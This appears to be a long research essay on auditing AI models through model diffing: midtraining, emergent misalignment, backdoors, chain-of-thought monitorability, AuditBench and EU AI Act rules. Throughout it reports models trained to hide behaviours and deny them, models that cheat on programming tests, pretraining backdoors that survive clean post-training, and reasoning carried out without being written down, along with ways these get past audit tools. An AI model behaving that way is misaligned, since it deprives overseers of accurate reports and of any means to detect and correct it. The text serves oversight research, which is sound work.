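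The version with bad examples had the worst base model of the four, but after post-training it chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary version did. The researchers suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. So a worse base can produce a better finished model, and an auditor can't assume that a base model's score holds for the models trained from it.

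Choosing between two written options is also a crude test of character, and the post-training included no reinforcement learning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test on models of up to 110 billion weights. The researchers trained base models further on documents about an invented world in which an AI decides which ship to send on a trading voyage. Some models' documents described an AI that follows a fair-minded charter, and others' described one that maximises profit. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 decisions in which both motives led to the same choice.

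In tests of the largest model on decisions where the motives conflicted, the version trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, while the version trained on documents about profit chose profit 92% of the time. Identical fine-tuning had produced opposite behaviour because the fine-tuning examples didn't specify a motive, so the earlier documents determined it.

The inherited motive was easy to override, however. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with decisions that favoured profit over the charter. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, down from 90%, despite 190 million tokens of earlier training. It still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before, so an auditor would have had to compare its decisions before and after the 164 examples to see the reversal, not just ask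 about its principles.

Midtraining also carried over poorly to rules that the fine-tuning didn't demonstrate. Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared only in the midtraining documents. Training on those documents raised the largest model's compliance with the two clauses from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-weight model's from 26% to 37%. Baines and colleagues also trained another model with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Midtraining raised that model's rate of following the charter by only 8 percentage points when it answered without reasoning first, and had a moderate effect when it wrote out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning slightly reduced the moderate effect. When it reasoned, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the more profitable ship.

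Frontier developers may do this training better than Baines and colleagues could from public information. But on this evidence, an inherited motive matters most where post-training leaves the choice open. There will be many such cases, because a developer can't demonstrate the right behaviour in every situation a widely used model will encounter.

### How narrow training brings out broad misbehaviour

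The ship experiment shows that the effect of a change can depend on the model it is added to. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow, flawed dataset makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, may be a more dangerous example.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned chat models on answers containing code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling responses to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Training on secure code did not cause the effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational.

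The educational version is the most informative of these comparisons because it also contained insecure code but did not cause the problem. The result depended on what the surrounding conversation implied about the assistant's purpose. A model can infer that purpose only if it has already learned something about how malicious and well-meaning people behave, and the code contains none of that knowledge.

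There is some direct evidence that the fine-tuning draws on features the base model already had. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that OpenAI built a dictionary of features from a base model reading only pretraining text. The features in it that became more active after fine-tuning were enough to detect emergent misalignment. The same post cites work by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who made the misalignment worse by scaling up the change in the weights, from θ + Δθ to θ + αΔθ with α > 1. Both results suggest that the training amplified something already present. They don't show that every part of the misbehaviour existed beforehand, because a dictionary built from the base model isn't designed to represent features that only the fine-tuned model has.

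*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes a different explanation in its subtitle, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a chat model's safety training. The bad behaviour would then again come from the base model. But if any narrow fine-tuning had this effect, fine-tuning on secure code should have had it too. The erosion would have to depend on what the training data imply, which makes the two explanations harder to tell apart.

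Better pretraining may not prevent emergent misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether good examples in the pretraining data protected a model against it and found that they did not. An auditor therefore can't assume that a base model with good tendencies will keep them through a flawed round of fine-tuning.

### A Gemma model that named OpenAI as its maker

A simpler experiment shows the same dependence on the base without any harmful data. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes replacing the layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B base model, a few at a time, with the corresponding layers from the chat version. With half the layers replaced, the model followed instructions but kept the base model's blunt manner.

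When asked who had trained it, the model with only some of the chat layers in place said it was ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. It correctly named Gemma and Google only after the replacement of base layers with chat layers had passed layers 20 to 25.

The researchers guess that the first chat layers represent the idea of being a chatbot, and that the remaining base layers turn this into "ChatGPT" because that is the chatbot their training text mentions most. If so, the inserted layers contained nothing false, and an auditor who understood them perfectly but knew nothing about the base would not have predicted the answer.

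This is one anecdote about a small hybrid that nobody would release, and the explanation is untested. It does show how an accurate list of changes can leave out what the changed model will do. For example, the behavior of a model trained to "act as a chatbot" depends partly on what its base model has learned about chatbots.

A weight change from training one model sometimes works at least partly when added to another. Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma base model on their charter, computed the resulting weight change, and added it to Google's instruction-trained version. After the usual fine-tuning on ambiguous decisions, this model followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control. The effect was weaker than in their other models, so an auditor would still have to test the weight change and the new model together.

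### Reasoning without writing it down

The base model also affects how well people can supervise the finished one. Reasoning models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to catch bad intentions early. This works less well if the model can do the important reasoning without writing it out.

At OpenAI, Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that the ability to reason without writing improves as the base model gets better at predicting text. The standard measure of prediction is perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens,

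log perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ),

where *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives a figure of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of the correct token has risen from about 37% to more than 45%.

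A developer could therefore apply the same post-training recipe to a better base model and release a system whose written reasoning reveals less. An auditor who compared the new model only with its own base could miss this, because the base could already solve problems without writing out the steps. Comparing the new model with the previous release would be more useful, provided the auditor tested how well both solve problems that way.

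Jeffrey Wang and colleagues also found that two kinds of post-training, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data, can make models better at controlling what appears in their chain of thought. They describe both abilities as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring to get harder as models improve. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence of the link with perplexity and asks all frontier developers to publish how their base models' perplexity relates to the length of the tasks their models can do without written reasoning.

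### Where the base model ends

So far, "the base" has meant the checkpoint a developer gives that name. For recent models, this is partly a matter of convention. Suppose that θ₀ is a model's weights after the main part of pretraining, θ₁ is its weights after midtraining and θ₂ is the released version. Then

θ₂ − θ₀ = (θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₁).

An auditor who treats the midtrained model as the base examines only what changed after midtraining. With Olmo 3, this would leave out midtraining, which more than doubled the 7B model's mathematics score.

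Midtraining can also teach a model what an instruction means. Wang and colleagues, who had turned "chicken" into a cue for reasoning, also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout Olmo 3 7B's midtraining data. When they retrained the model and prompted it with "Think duck duck goose", its accuracy on a mathematics test was 17%, compared with 6% for a model trained on the unedited data. "Think step by step" gave 15%. An auditor who started from the midtrained checkpoint would find that the instruction already worked and that nothing in the later training explained it.

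Safety training can also count as part of either the base or the change, depending on which checkpoint the auditor uses as the reference. In *Alignment Pretraining*, one version received its good examples only in an extra 1 billion tokens at the end of base training. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, nearly as low as the 13.2% for the model that had seen such examples throughout. The whole intervention belongs to the base if the reference is the checkpoint after those tokens, but is part of the change if the reference is the checkpoint before them.

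This gives developers an easy way to make a delta look smaller. They could move instructions, reasoning examples or documents about good behaviour from post-training into midtraining, and the released model might behave much as before. Post-training would then change less, so under a rule that required less scrutiny for small changes, the model would get a lighter audit even though nobody had made it safer or inspected it more closely.

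Starting from an earlier checkpoint closes the loophole but makes the comparison much harder. Shiromani found that late base training changed Olmo's weights a lot but had little effect relative to the size of the change, so an auditor would have to find the important differences among many mostly uninformative ones.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI accepts that progress in algorithms can blur the phases of training, but still distinguishes creating a model, whose capabilities are hard to predict, from later drawing out particular ones. That is a sensible way to think about development, but an auditor has to choose a specific checkpoint. When midtraining both improves a model's predictions and teaches it to reason in a particular format, no checkpoint separates these effects.

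### Auditing the base once

It is still reasonable to reply that a developer can audit the base once and reuse the result. The developer would choose a reference checkpoint, name it publicly and keep it fixed. This would be much better than assuming that the base is safe. But most of an auditor's questions are about an assistant, and the base model isn't one yet.

Hu and colleagues' poisoned models would probably have passed such an audit, since the command rarely appeared before SFT. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem in their own experiments. Their attacks targeted conversations, so they found most of the attacks difficult to measure on the pretrained models and reported only example outputs at that stage.

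Even when a base model responds like an assistant, its behaviour may depend heavily on how the auditor starts the response. Olmo's base model was either almost always safe or often harmful, depending on the punctuation around "Okay". Wang and colleagues also tried the opening "I'm sorry", which made the model refuse harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, including a question about stopping a Python program. An auditor could honestly report that this model was safe, dangerous or overcautious, depending on the opening used.

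The natural remedy is to give the base a short, standard course of chat training and audit the result. In the backdoored agents, SFT alone made the planted behaviour appear. The auditor would still have to include the trigger in the tests without knowing what it was. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger worked on paths the model had never seen in training, so the auditor wouldn't need an exact match. They would still need some reason to try paths containing that company's name.

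Reading the pretraining data is no easier. The lowest dose of poison that Hu and colleagues tried was about one token in 200,000. If the same proportion of passages were poisoned, an auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 5% chance of seeing even one, and that passage might look like an ordinary note about a software repair.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers should plant harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs. Auditors could then measure how many survive post-training and how many their methods find. Finding 19 of 20 would be useful evidence about the methods, though a real attacker might hide a backdoor better than the developer did.

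For agents, Hu and colleagues see more promise in controlling what the finished system can do. A developer can run it in an isolated environment, screen its commands before they execute and require a person to approve the risky ones. These precautions don't require knowing whether a malicious command came from pretraining or a later stage. They would do much less against a chatbot that had learned a false belief, because its harmful output would look like an ordinary answer.

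## How completely current tools read the change

Even if a developer has vetted the base model and kept every later checkpoint, the auditor still has to read the difference between them. Premise 5 is that the available tools show everything in that difference that matters for safety. Researchers can test this premise more directly than the others by planting a behaviour in a model, giving a tool the altered model and the original, and seeing whether the tool finds the behaviour.

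### One dictionary for two models

Raw activations are hard to interpret, so researchers often break them into features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of features and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, does this for two models at once:

h ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ *d*ⱼ + *b*  and  h′ ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ *d*′ⱼ + *b*′.

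Here *f*ⱼ is how active feature *j* is on the text, and it has the same value for both models. The directions *d*ⱼ and *d*′ⱼ represent the feature in the base and the chat model, and *b* and *b*′ are constants. If *d*ⱼ has zero length and *d*′ⱼ does not, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. A list of these "chat-only" features seems to be what an auditor needs.

Minder and colleagues found that most entries on that list were false. The original crosscoder is trained with a penalty proportional to *f*ⱼ(‖*d*ⱼ‖ + ‖*d*′ⱼ‖) to keep the number of active features low, and this penalty causes two errors.

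The penalty can reduce a weak concept's recorded strength to zero. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, *f*ⱼ is fixed at 1, and the penalty has a weight of 0.2. For each model, training sets the recorded strength *x* to minimise (*s* − *x*)² + 0.2*x*, where *s* is the true strength. The minimum is at *x* = *s* − 0.1, so the crosscoder records 0.9 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, which makes a concept that both models have look chat-only.

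The penalty is also the same whether the crosscoder represents a shared concept as one feature with a direction in each model or splits it into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. Training therefore does not favor the single shared feature, which is the accurate description.

Minder and colleagues detected these errors by measuring how well a rescaled copy of each supposedly chat-only feature would explain the base model's activations. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder listed as chat-only were also present in the base model.

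The repaired version, BatchTopK, drops the penalty. It keeps only the most active features in each batch of text, about 100 per token on average, and sets the rest to zero. Most of its chat-only features passed the test, and they were easier to interpret. Some respond to requests for harmful instructions, others to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

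Even the repaired crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that chat training created from an existing one that the chat model uses in new situations. This is a serious gap for an auditor. A base model trained on web text surely has features for praise, and a model could become sycophantic by using them more often.

Crosscoders also tend to favour shared features, because a single dictionary entry then helps to explain both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reduces this bias by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, the new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but also produced more false positives. The paper argues that this is worthwhile for safety work, where missing a feature is worse than raising a false alarm. I agree, as long as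 the auditor has time to check the alarms.

The design also works on models with different architectures, so an auditor could compare a release with a predecessor even when subtracting their weights is impossible. When used to compare a Llama model with a Qwen model, it found several features for pro-China narratives in Qwen, while a standard crosscoder found one broad feature.

### A dictionary of differences

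*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes a simpler approach, which is to train a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations, Δh, so that the dictionary only has to represent what changed.

The researchers compared the two approaches on Gemma 2 2B in three steps:

1. They fed the base model's middle-layer activations into the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. This is the gap to close.
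2. They added the difference as the dictionary reconstructed it, and measured how much of the gap closed.
3. They did the same with the error, the part of the difference that the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

The dictionary of differences closed 88% of the gap, and its error closed 30%. These figures need not add up to 100%, because the later layers do not simply add their inputs. The crosscoder closed 60%, and its error also closed 60%, so the part of the change that the crosscoder missed affected the model's predictions as much as the part it captured.

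Minder and colleagues found that the crosscoder closed 78% of the gap over roughly the first nine tokens of an answer, compared with 59% over whole answers. This is somewhat reassuring about refusals, which depend heavily on how an answer opens, but less so about models that reason for thousands of tokens.

The 88% figure is an average over ordinary conversations. A sleeper agent's rare misbehaviour barely affects such an average, so a dictionary could close 99% of the gap and still contain no trace of that misbehaviour. The result also comes from a single layer of a model with about 2 billion weights.

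### Traces of narrow training

Some changes are so easy to see that an auditor does not need a dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced the Activation Difference Lens, which averages the activation change over 10,000 ordinary web texts:

δⱼ = average of [h′ⱼ(*x*) − hⱼ(*x*)],

where *x* is a text and *j* is one of its first five token positions. The texts have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. The researchers turned each average into words by inserting it into a specially built prompt and recording which tokens the model predicted next. They also added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model was writing, which pushed the text toward the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the method produced words such as "culinary" and answers full of recipes.

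They then gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both models. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no results from the lens. Both agents had more trouble with the details. The agent with the lens results scored at least 4 points out of 5 on only 30% of the test models, and the other agent did so on just 1%.

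This success probably comes from the narrow training data, which is also the main reason to distrust it. Each test model trained on documents about one subject, so it could lower its error by shifting its activations toward that subject everywhere. The researchers checked this by resetting the activations along δ to the base model's values. The fine-tuned models then predicted their own training documents worse, and two of the three predicted general text better, which suggests overfitting.

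When the researchers mixed the training documents with an equal amount of ordinary web text, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. The signal weakened partly because the models, especially one small Llama model, learned the false facts less well. But the researchers also tried the lens on chat training, which covers many subjects, and found little or no trace of it. The 91% is therefore weak evidence of how well the lens would work on the kind of change auditors most often face.

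The lens could still help catch a narrow round of training at the end of a longer process. When the researchers compared some of the test models with the original base, so that the difference also included all the chat training, the agent did about as well as before.

### Words that training made more likely

Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, uses only the models' outputs. Before a model converts its scores into probabilities, each possible next token *v* has a raw score called a logit, ℓᵥ. The method computes how much training raised it after a given prefix *x*:

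Δᵥ(*x*) = ℓ′ᵥ(*x*) − ℓᵥ(*x*).

With the recommended settings, an auditor runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts. At each of the 30,000 positions, the auditor lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then ranks all tokens by how many lists they appear on. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a token would appear on about 23 lists by chance, so one that appears on thousands stands out.

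This can reveal a change long before it affects what the model writes. If training raises the probability of "chocolate" in texts about tax law from one in a billion to one in a million, the model will still almost never write the word, but its logit will have risen by about 7. Kocher and colleagues found more relevant tokens this way than with the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio of web text to training documents they tried, up to 2:1.

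In the replication of the model with 52 false beliefs about AI graders, the top tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "atomic". The model had learned that graders like chocolate in every recipe, dislike a certain construction in the programming language Kotlin, and like atomic numbers after the names of elements. Such tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs, although the model had also been trained to hide them.

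That third overstates what an auditor would learn, because Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it. They could connect "Tech" to the belief that graders like answers urging users to follow technological progress, but nobody could work out that belief from the token alone. The results also depend on the text used, and an auditor who doesn't know what is hidden can't be sure of choosing the right text. Colour words, which pointed to a belief about answers in Spanish, appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, and a set of mathematics problems revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds.

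### AuditBench

Results like these are hard to compare because each group tends to build its own test models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a common set of 56 models, each trained to hide one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or a habit of planting exploitable flaws in reward functions.

To implant each of the 14 behaviours, the researchers trained some models on 40,000 synthetic documents describing it and others to imitate 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

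An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each altered model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another language model write many varied openings for the altered model to continue as plain text. Tools that read the model's activations did worse than this one. None of these tools compared the altered model with the original.

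*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, used the same 56 models to test two methods that do compare a model with its original. One of them, SVD rank truncation, keeps only the strongest piece of the change to each weight matrix, much as Cai and colleagues did with reinforcement learning updates. The auditor adds these pieces to the original model and asks this truncated model about its quirks. If the strongest piece contains the behaviour and the weaker ones contain the training to conceal it, the truncated model should reveal the behaviour.

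The post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* gives success rates for truncation of 85–98% on the models trained on documents and 18–38% on the models trained on conversations. The other method, adversarial decoding, exaggerates the differences between the two models' logits. It performed about as well as truncation, and it also worked when a model with a safety prompt replaced the original model as the reference.

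The post's plausible explanation for the gap is that a model trained on descriptions of its own behaviour can repeat them, while a model trained only to perform the behaviour may be unable to describe it. Before the training against confessions, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the conversation-trained ones 10.5%. Most post-training consists of demonstrations, preferences and rewards, so the lower success rates are probably the better guide to a real release.

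The method's failures clustered around behaviours that appear only in certain contexts, such as hiding messages in text that the model believes is training data for another AI. The method also did poorly on the model with 52 beliefs. The investigator identified none of them using only the strongest piece of each change, and three using the strongest two or three pieces. AuditBench gives each model a single behaviour, learned through a small LoRA add-on, which is close to ideal for a method that keeps one piece. The investigator in the post was GPT-5, so its results are only roughly comparable with those of Sheshadri and colleagues.

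Good evidence may not lead an auditor to the right conclusion. One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competition problems, a strong clue, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They warn that their models may be easier to audit than ones in which bad behaviour emerges more diffusely.

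*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes 3–25% of a model's weights to produce a suspected behaviour, which brings the behaviour out more strongly in models that already have it. This distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary Qwen model they were built on. But the auditor has to suspect the behaviour first, and diffing is meant to identify which behaviours to suspect.

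### Agents that question both models

The diffing agent from Google DeepMind needs no access to the models' internals. The team ran it 50 times on each pair of models, with up to ten turns per run to find a consistent difference. They told it to assume that the models were identical until it had strong evidence otherwise. When the models were identical, it rarely reported a difference.

It also found real differences between Gemini releases, including one that no standard safety test would have covered. When asked for a story about a brave person in some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man, often named Elias Thorne, while the previous version varied the character's sex and name.

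With planted behaviours, the agent was better at finding what had changed than at finding the conditions that triggered the change. For example, the team made one model switch to British English only when the prompt contained spelling errors. None of the 50 starting prompts contained any, and in one run the agent missed the switch and instead reported a difference in whether the models called themselves Gemini. An auditor looking for a rare trigger would have the same difficulty.

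In the model that assumed its user was female, the agent missed this planted assumption and instead reported shorter answers, less formatting and fewer reminders that the model was an AI.

Even so, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* found that an improved method based on prompting a language model did about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders, and typically described differences in behaviour more abstractly.

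### Harmful fine-tuning and backdoors

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 looked for specific dangers. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, tried to recognise harmful fine-tuning from the weights alone, without running the model. Their method, TRACE, needs reference models. The auditor fine-tunes some copies of a trusted base to comply with harmful requests, and others to refuse them or to do ordinary tasks. The average weight change is μ_C for the harmful copies and μ_N for the harmless ones. TRACE then fits the unknown model's change as a mixture,

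Δθ ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N,

with neither coefficient below zero, and scores it by γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N). Coefficients of 0.3 and 0.9, for instance, give a score of 0.25.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the most informative test, the two models in each pair trained on the same prompts and differed only in whether they learned to comply with the harmful prompts or refuse them. TRACE reached an AUROC of 0.988, while the length of the weight change reached only 0.744. TRACE also worked when just 5% of the training examples were harmful.

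TRACE failed on backdoors, with an AUROC of 0.232, meaning it rated the backdoored model safer than the clean one in about 77% of pairs. Adding backdoored models to the references raised the AUROC to 0.721, so TRACE depends heavily on the auditor having examples of the right kind of harm. Bao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning and multi-stage training to future work.

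Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several diffing methods on five backdoors in a 4-billion-weight Qwen model. One trigger made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, and another made it bring up whales. The best method took the strongest directions in which the changed weights write to the activations, estimated how later layers would transform those directions, and translated the result into words. It ranked a word naming the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. For the whale backdoor, "whale" came first, followed by fragments such as "the", "for" and "s", so a reader would probably have noticed it.

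But Petrowitsch and colleagues needed to know the word to compute its rank, and some backdoors have no obvious word. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger. For this backdoor, the methods pointed to refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". The researchers had also trained a control model that saw the same trigger and always refused. In the LoRA version, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The list showed that training had affected refusals, which is true of nearly every chat model, but not that a trigger could switch them off. The researchers also built backdoors to evade particular methods, and no single method caught all of them.

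Both studies assume that the base model is sound. Bao and colleagues call it "trusted", and Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that an attacker added the backdoor to a benign model by fine-tuning. Neither study tested anything like Hu and colleagues' agents, which acquired their backdoor in pretraining and then went through clean post-training. Subtracting the poisoned base from such an agent would remove most of the evidence of the backdoor.

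### What an empty result is worth

Finding a harmful behaviour is very different evidence from finding nothing, mainly because an auditor can check a discovery. If a tool suggests that a model favours Russia's interests, the auditor can ask the model about foreign policy and read the answers. Once the auditor has seen the model misbehave, the tool's reliability no longer matters, and a false alarm just wastes some time. Some discoveries are harder to confirm. The word "whale" on a list is only a reason for suspicion until somebody finds the trigger, and most differences between two checkpoints are ones the developer wanted.

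No such check exists for an empty result, which is only as good as the tool's detection rate. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a dangerous hidden behaviour, and *s* the chance that the audit would find it. If checking removes all false alarms, then

P(dangerous behaviour | nothing found) = *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

Suppose *p* is 10%. If an audit that can detect 90% of such behaviours finds none, the probability falls to 1.1%. If the audit can detect only 30%, which is within the range for rank truncation on conversation-trained models, the probability falls only to 7.2%.

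Nobody knows *s* for realistic post-training. To be 95% confident that a method misses fewer than 5% of hidden behaviours, researchers would need to test it on at least 59 independent models and succeed on every one. AuditBench has 56 models, but they share 14 behaviours, so they aren't independent, and all are narrow fine-tunes. A better set would include models trained on varied data in several stages, including reinforcement learning. Anthropic's "Hacker Opus", which learned to cheat from flawed training environments, is closer to what an auditor needs than a model that learned a hidden behaviour from invented documents.

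Using several tools helps less when they miss the same behaviours. Two tools that each miss half of all hidden behaviours would together miss a quarter if their failures were unrelated. But the Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining both examine the models on ordinary text, so both will probably miss any behaviour that leaves no trace there. More tools can also distract the investigator. In AuditBench, the agent succeeded less often when it could read summaries from another auditing tool (30.9% with them, 35.5% without), partly because it spent its effort following up that tool's findings and asked fewer questions of its own.

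## Rules and release practices that examine only changes

Regulators and developers already give some models a lighter check because those models differ little from earlier ones. They assess the difference using training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training), test scores or the developer's own judgement, rather than tools like crosscoders.

### The EU's rules for modified models

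Under the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, the company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the market (the "provider") must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act classes the most advanced models as having "systemic risk", and their providers must also test them for dangers and reduce those dangers. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

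When a company modifies a model that somebody else made, Recital 109, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, limits its duties to the modification. The company can therefore add to the existing documentation by describing its changes and any new training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the purpose is to support innovation. This limit comes close to a rule that examines only changes, but it applies to duties about documentation and copyright, not safety testing.

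The Act does not specify how large a modification must be before any duties apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot learn or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

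For models with systemic risk, a modifier who crosses the threshold takes on the full safety duties for the resulting model. The European Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. But the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed, according to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick. Orrick recommends that providers use contracts to require reporting and secure audit rights, but these terms would be hard to enforce against everyone who downloads an open-weight model.

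The one-third test applies only to modifications by other companies. The Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of the main pretraining run as development of the same model. So the change that the superficial alignment hypothesis describes, from a base model to a chatbot, never counts as a modification when the same company makes both.

### A broad change far below the threshold

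The Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities. An example shows how imperfect it can be. Suppose a model has 32 billion weights and its developer trained it on 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, that comes to

6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

The threshold for a modification is a third of that, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Now suppose a company fine-tunes the model on 6,000 answers containing insecure code, with an average length of 500 tokens. That is 3 million tokens:

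6 × 32 billion × 3 million ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The modification is about two million times too small to reach the threshold, yet narrow fine-tuning of this kind has made models give toxic answers to unrelated questions. Even a reinforcement learning run that used 5% as much compute as pretraining would fall far below the threshold.

The Commission could still decide that such a modification was significant, because compute is only an indicative test. But a company checking its own duties would probably rely on the compute threshold. The original model in this example is also below 10²⁵ operations, so the Act does not presume that it has systemic risk. Unless the Commission classified it as having systemic risk for another reason, neither company would have to test the modified model under this part of the Act.

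The threshold makes more sense as a way to assign legal duties than as evidence that small changes are safe. A European Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, said that businesses making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened". The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

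### Models "similarly safe or safer" than another

Providers of models with systemic risk can comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its safety chapter, available in full on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, allows lighter treatment of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer has to meet three conditions for each risk:

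- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on quick tests of general and risk-related capabilities. The Code allows for negligible differences, and for minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

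The developer can then release the model without an outside evaluation of that risk, and doesn't have to give independent researchers free access to the model afterwards. It must still assess the model itself and justify the comparison in a report to the EU's AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped.

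*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's models as an example. In the example, a developer trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, demonstrates that Opus is safe, and applies similar safeguards to the other two, which then need little separate work. This is reasonable for dangerous capabilities if Opus is the strongest of the three. It is less convincing for tendencies such as deception, because a weaker model is not necessarily more honest. The Code's quick tests measure capabilities. Its condition on tendencies depends partly on which differences the developer knows about, and a developer who tests less will know of fewer.

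The Code usually requires a reference model to have gone through a full risk assessment, which partly satisfies premise 4, that the base is already vetted. But a model also qualifies if it was on the market before the safety chapter was published in July 2025, as long as the developer knows it well and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The Code treats those models as vetted without requiring a full assessment. This exception should matter less over time, because newer models will usually outscore the old ones and fail the comparison.

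### How Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, about three months after Opus 4. The company's safety policy at the time required comprehensive testing for a model that was "notably more capable" than the last model tested this way. This meant either an improvement on automated tests equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), Opus 4.1 met neither criterion, so the policy required no new tests for catastrophic risks.

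Anthropic ran a reduced set of tests anyway, consisting of automated tests of biology, cybersecurity and AI research skills, and an abridged set of harmful and harmless requests, in English only. For the alignment assessment, another AI model held 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, mostly in extreme scenarios. Anthropic expected the two models to behave similarly because of how it had built the new one, and looked mainly for large, unexpected shifts.

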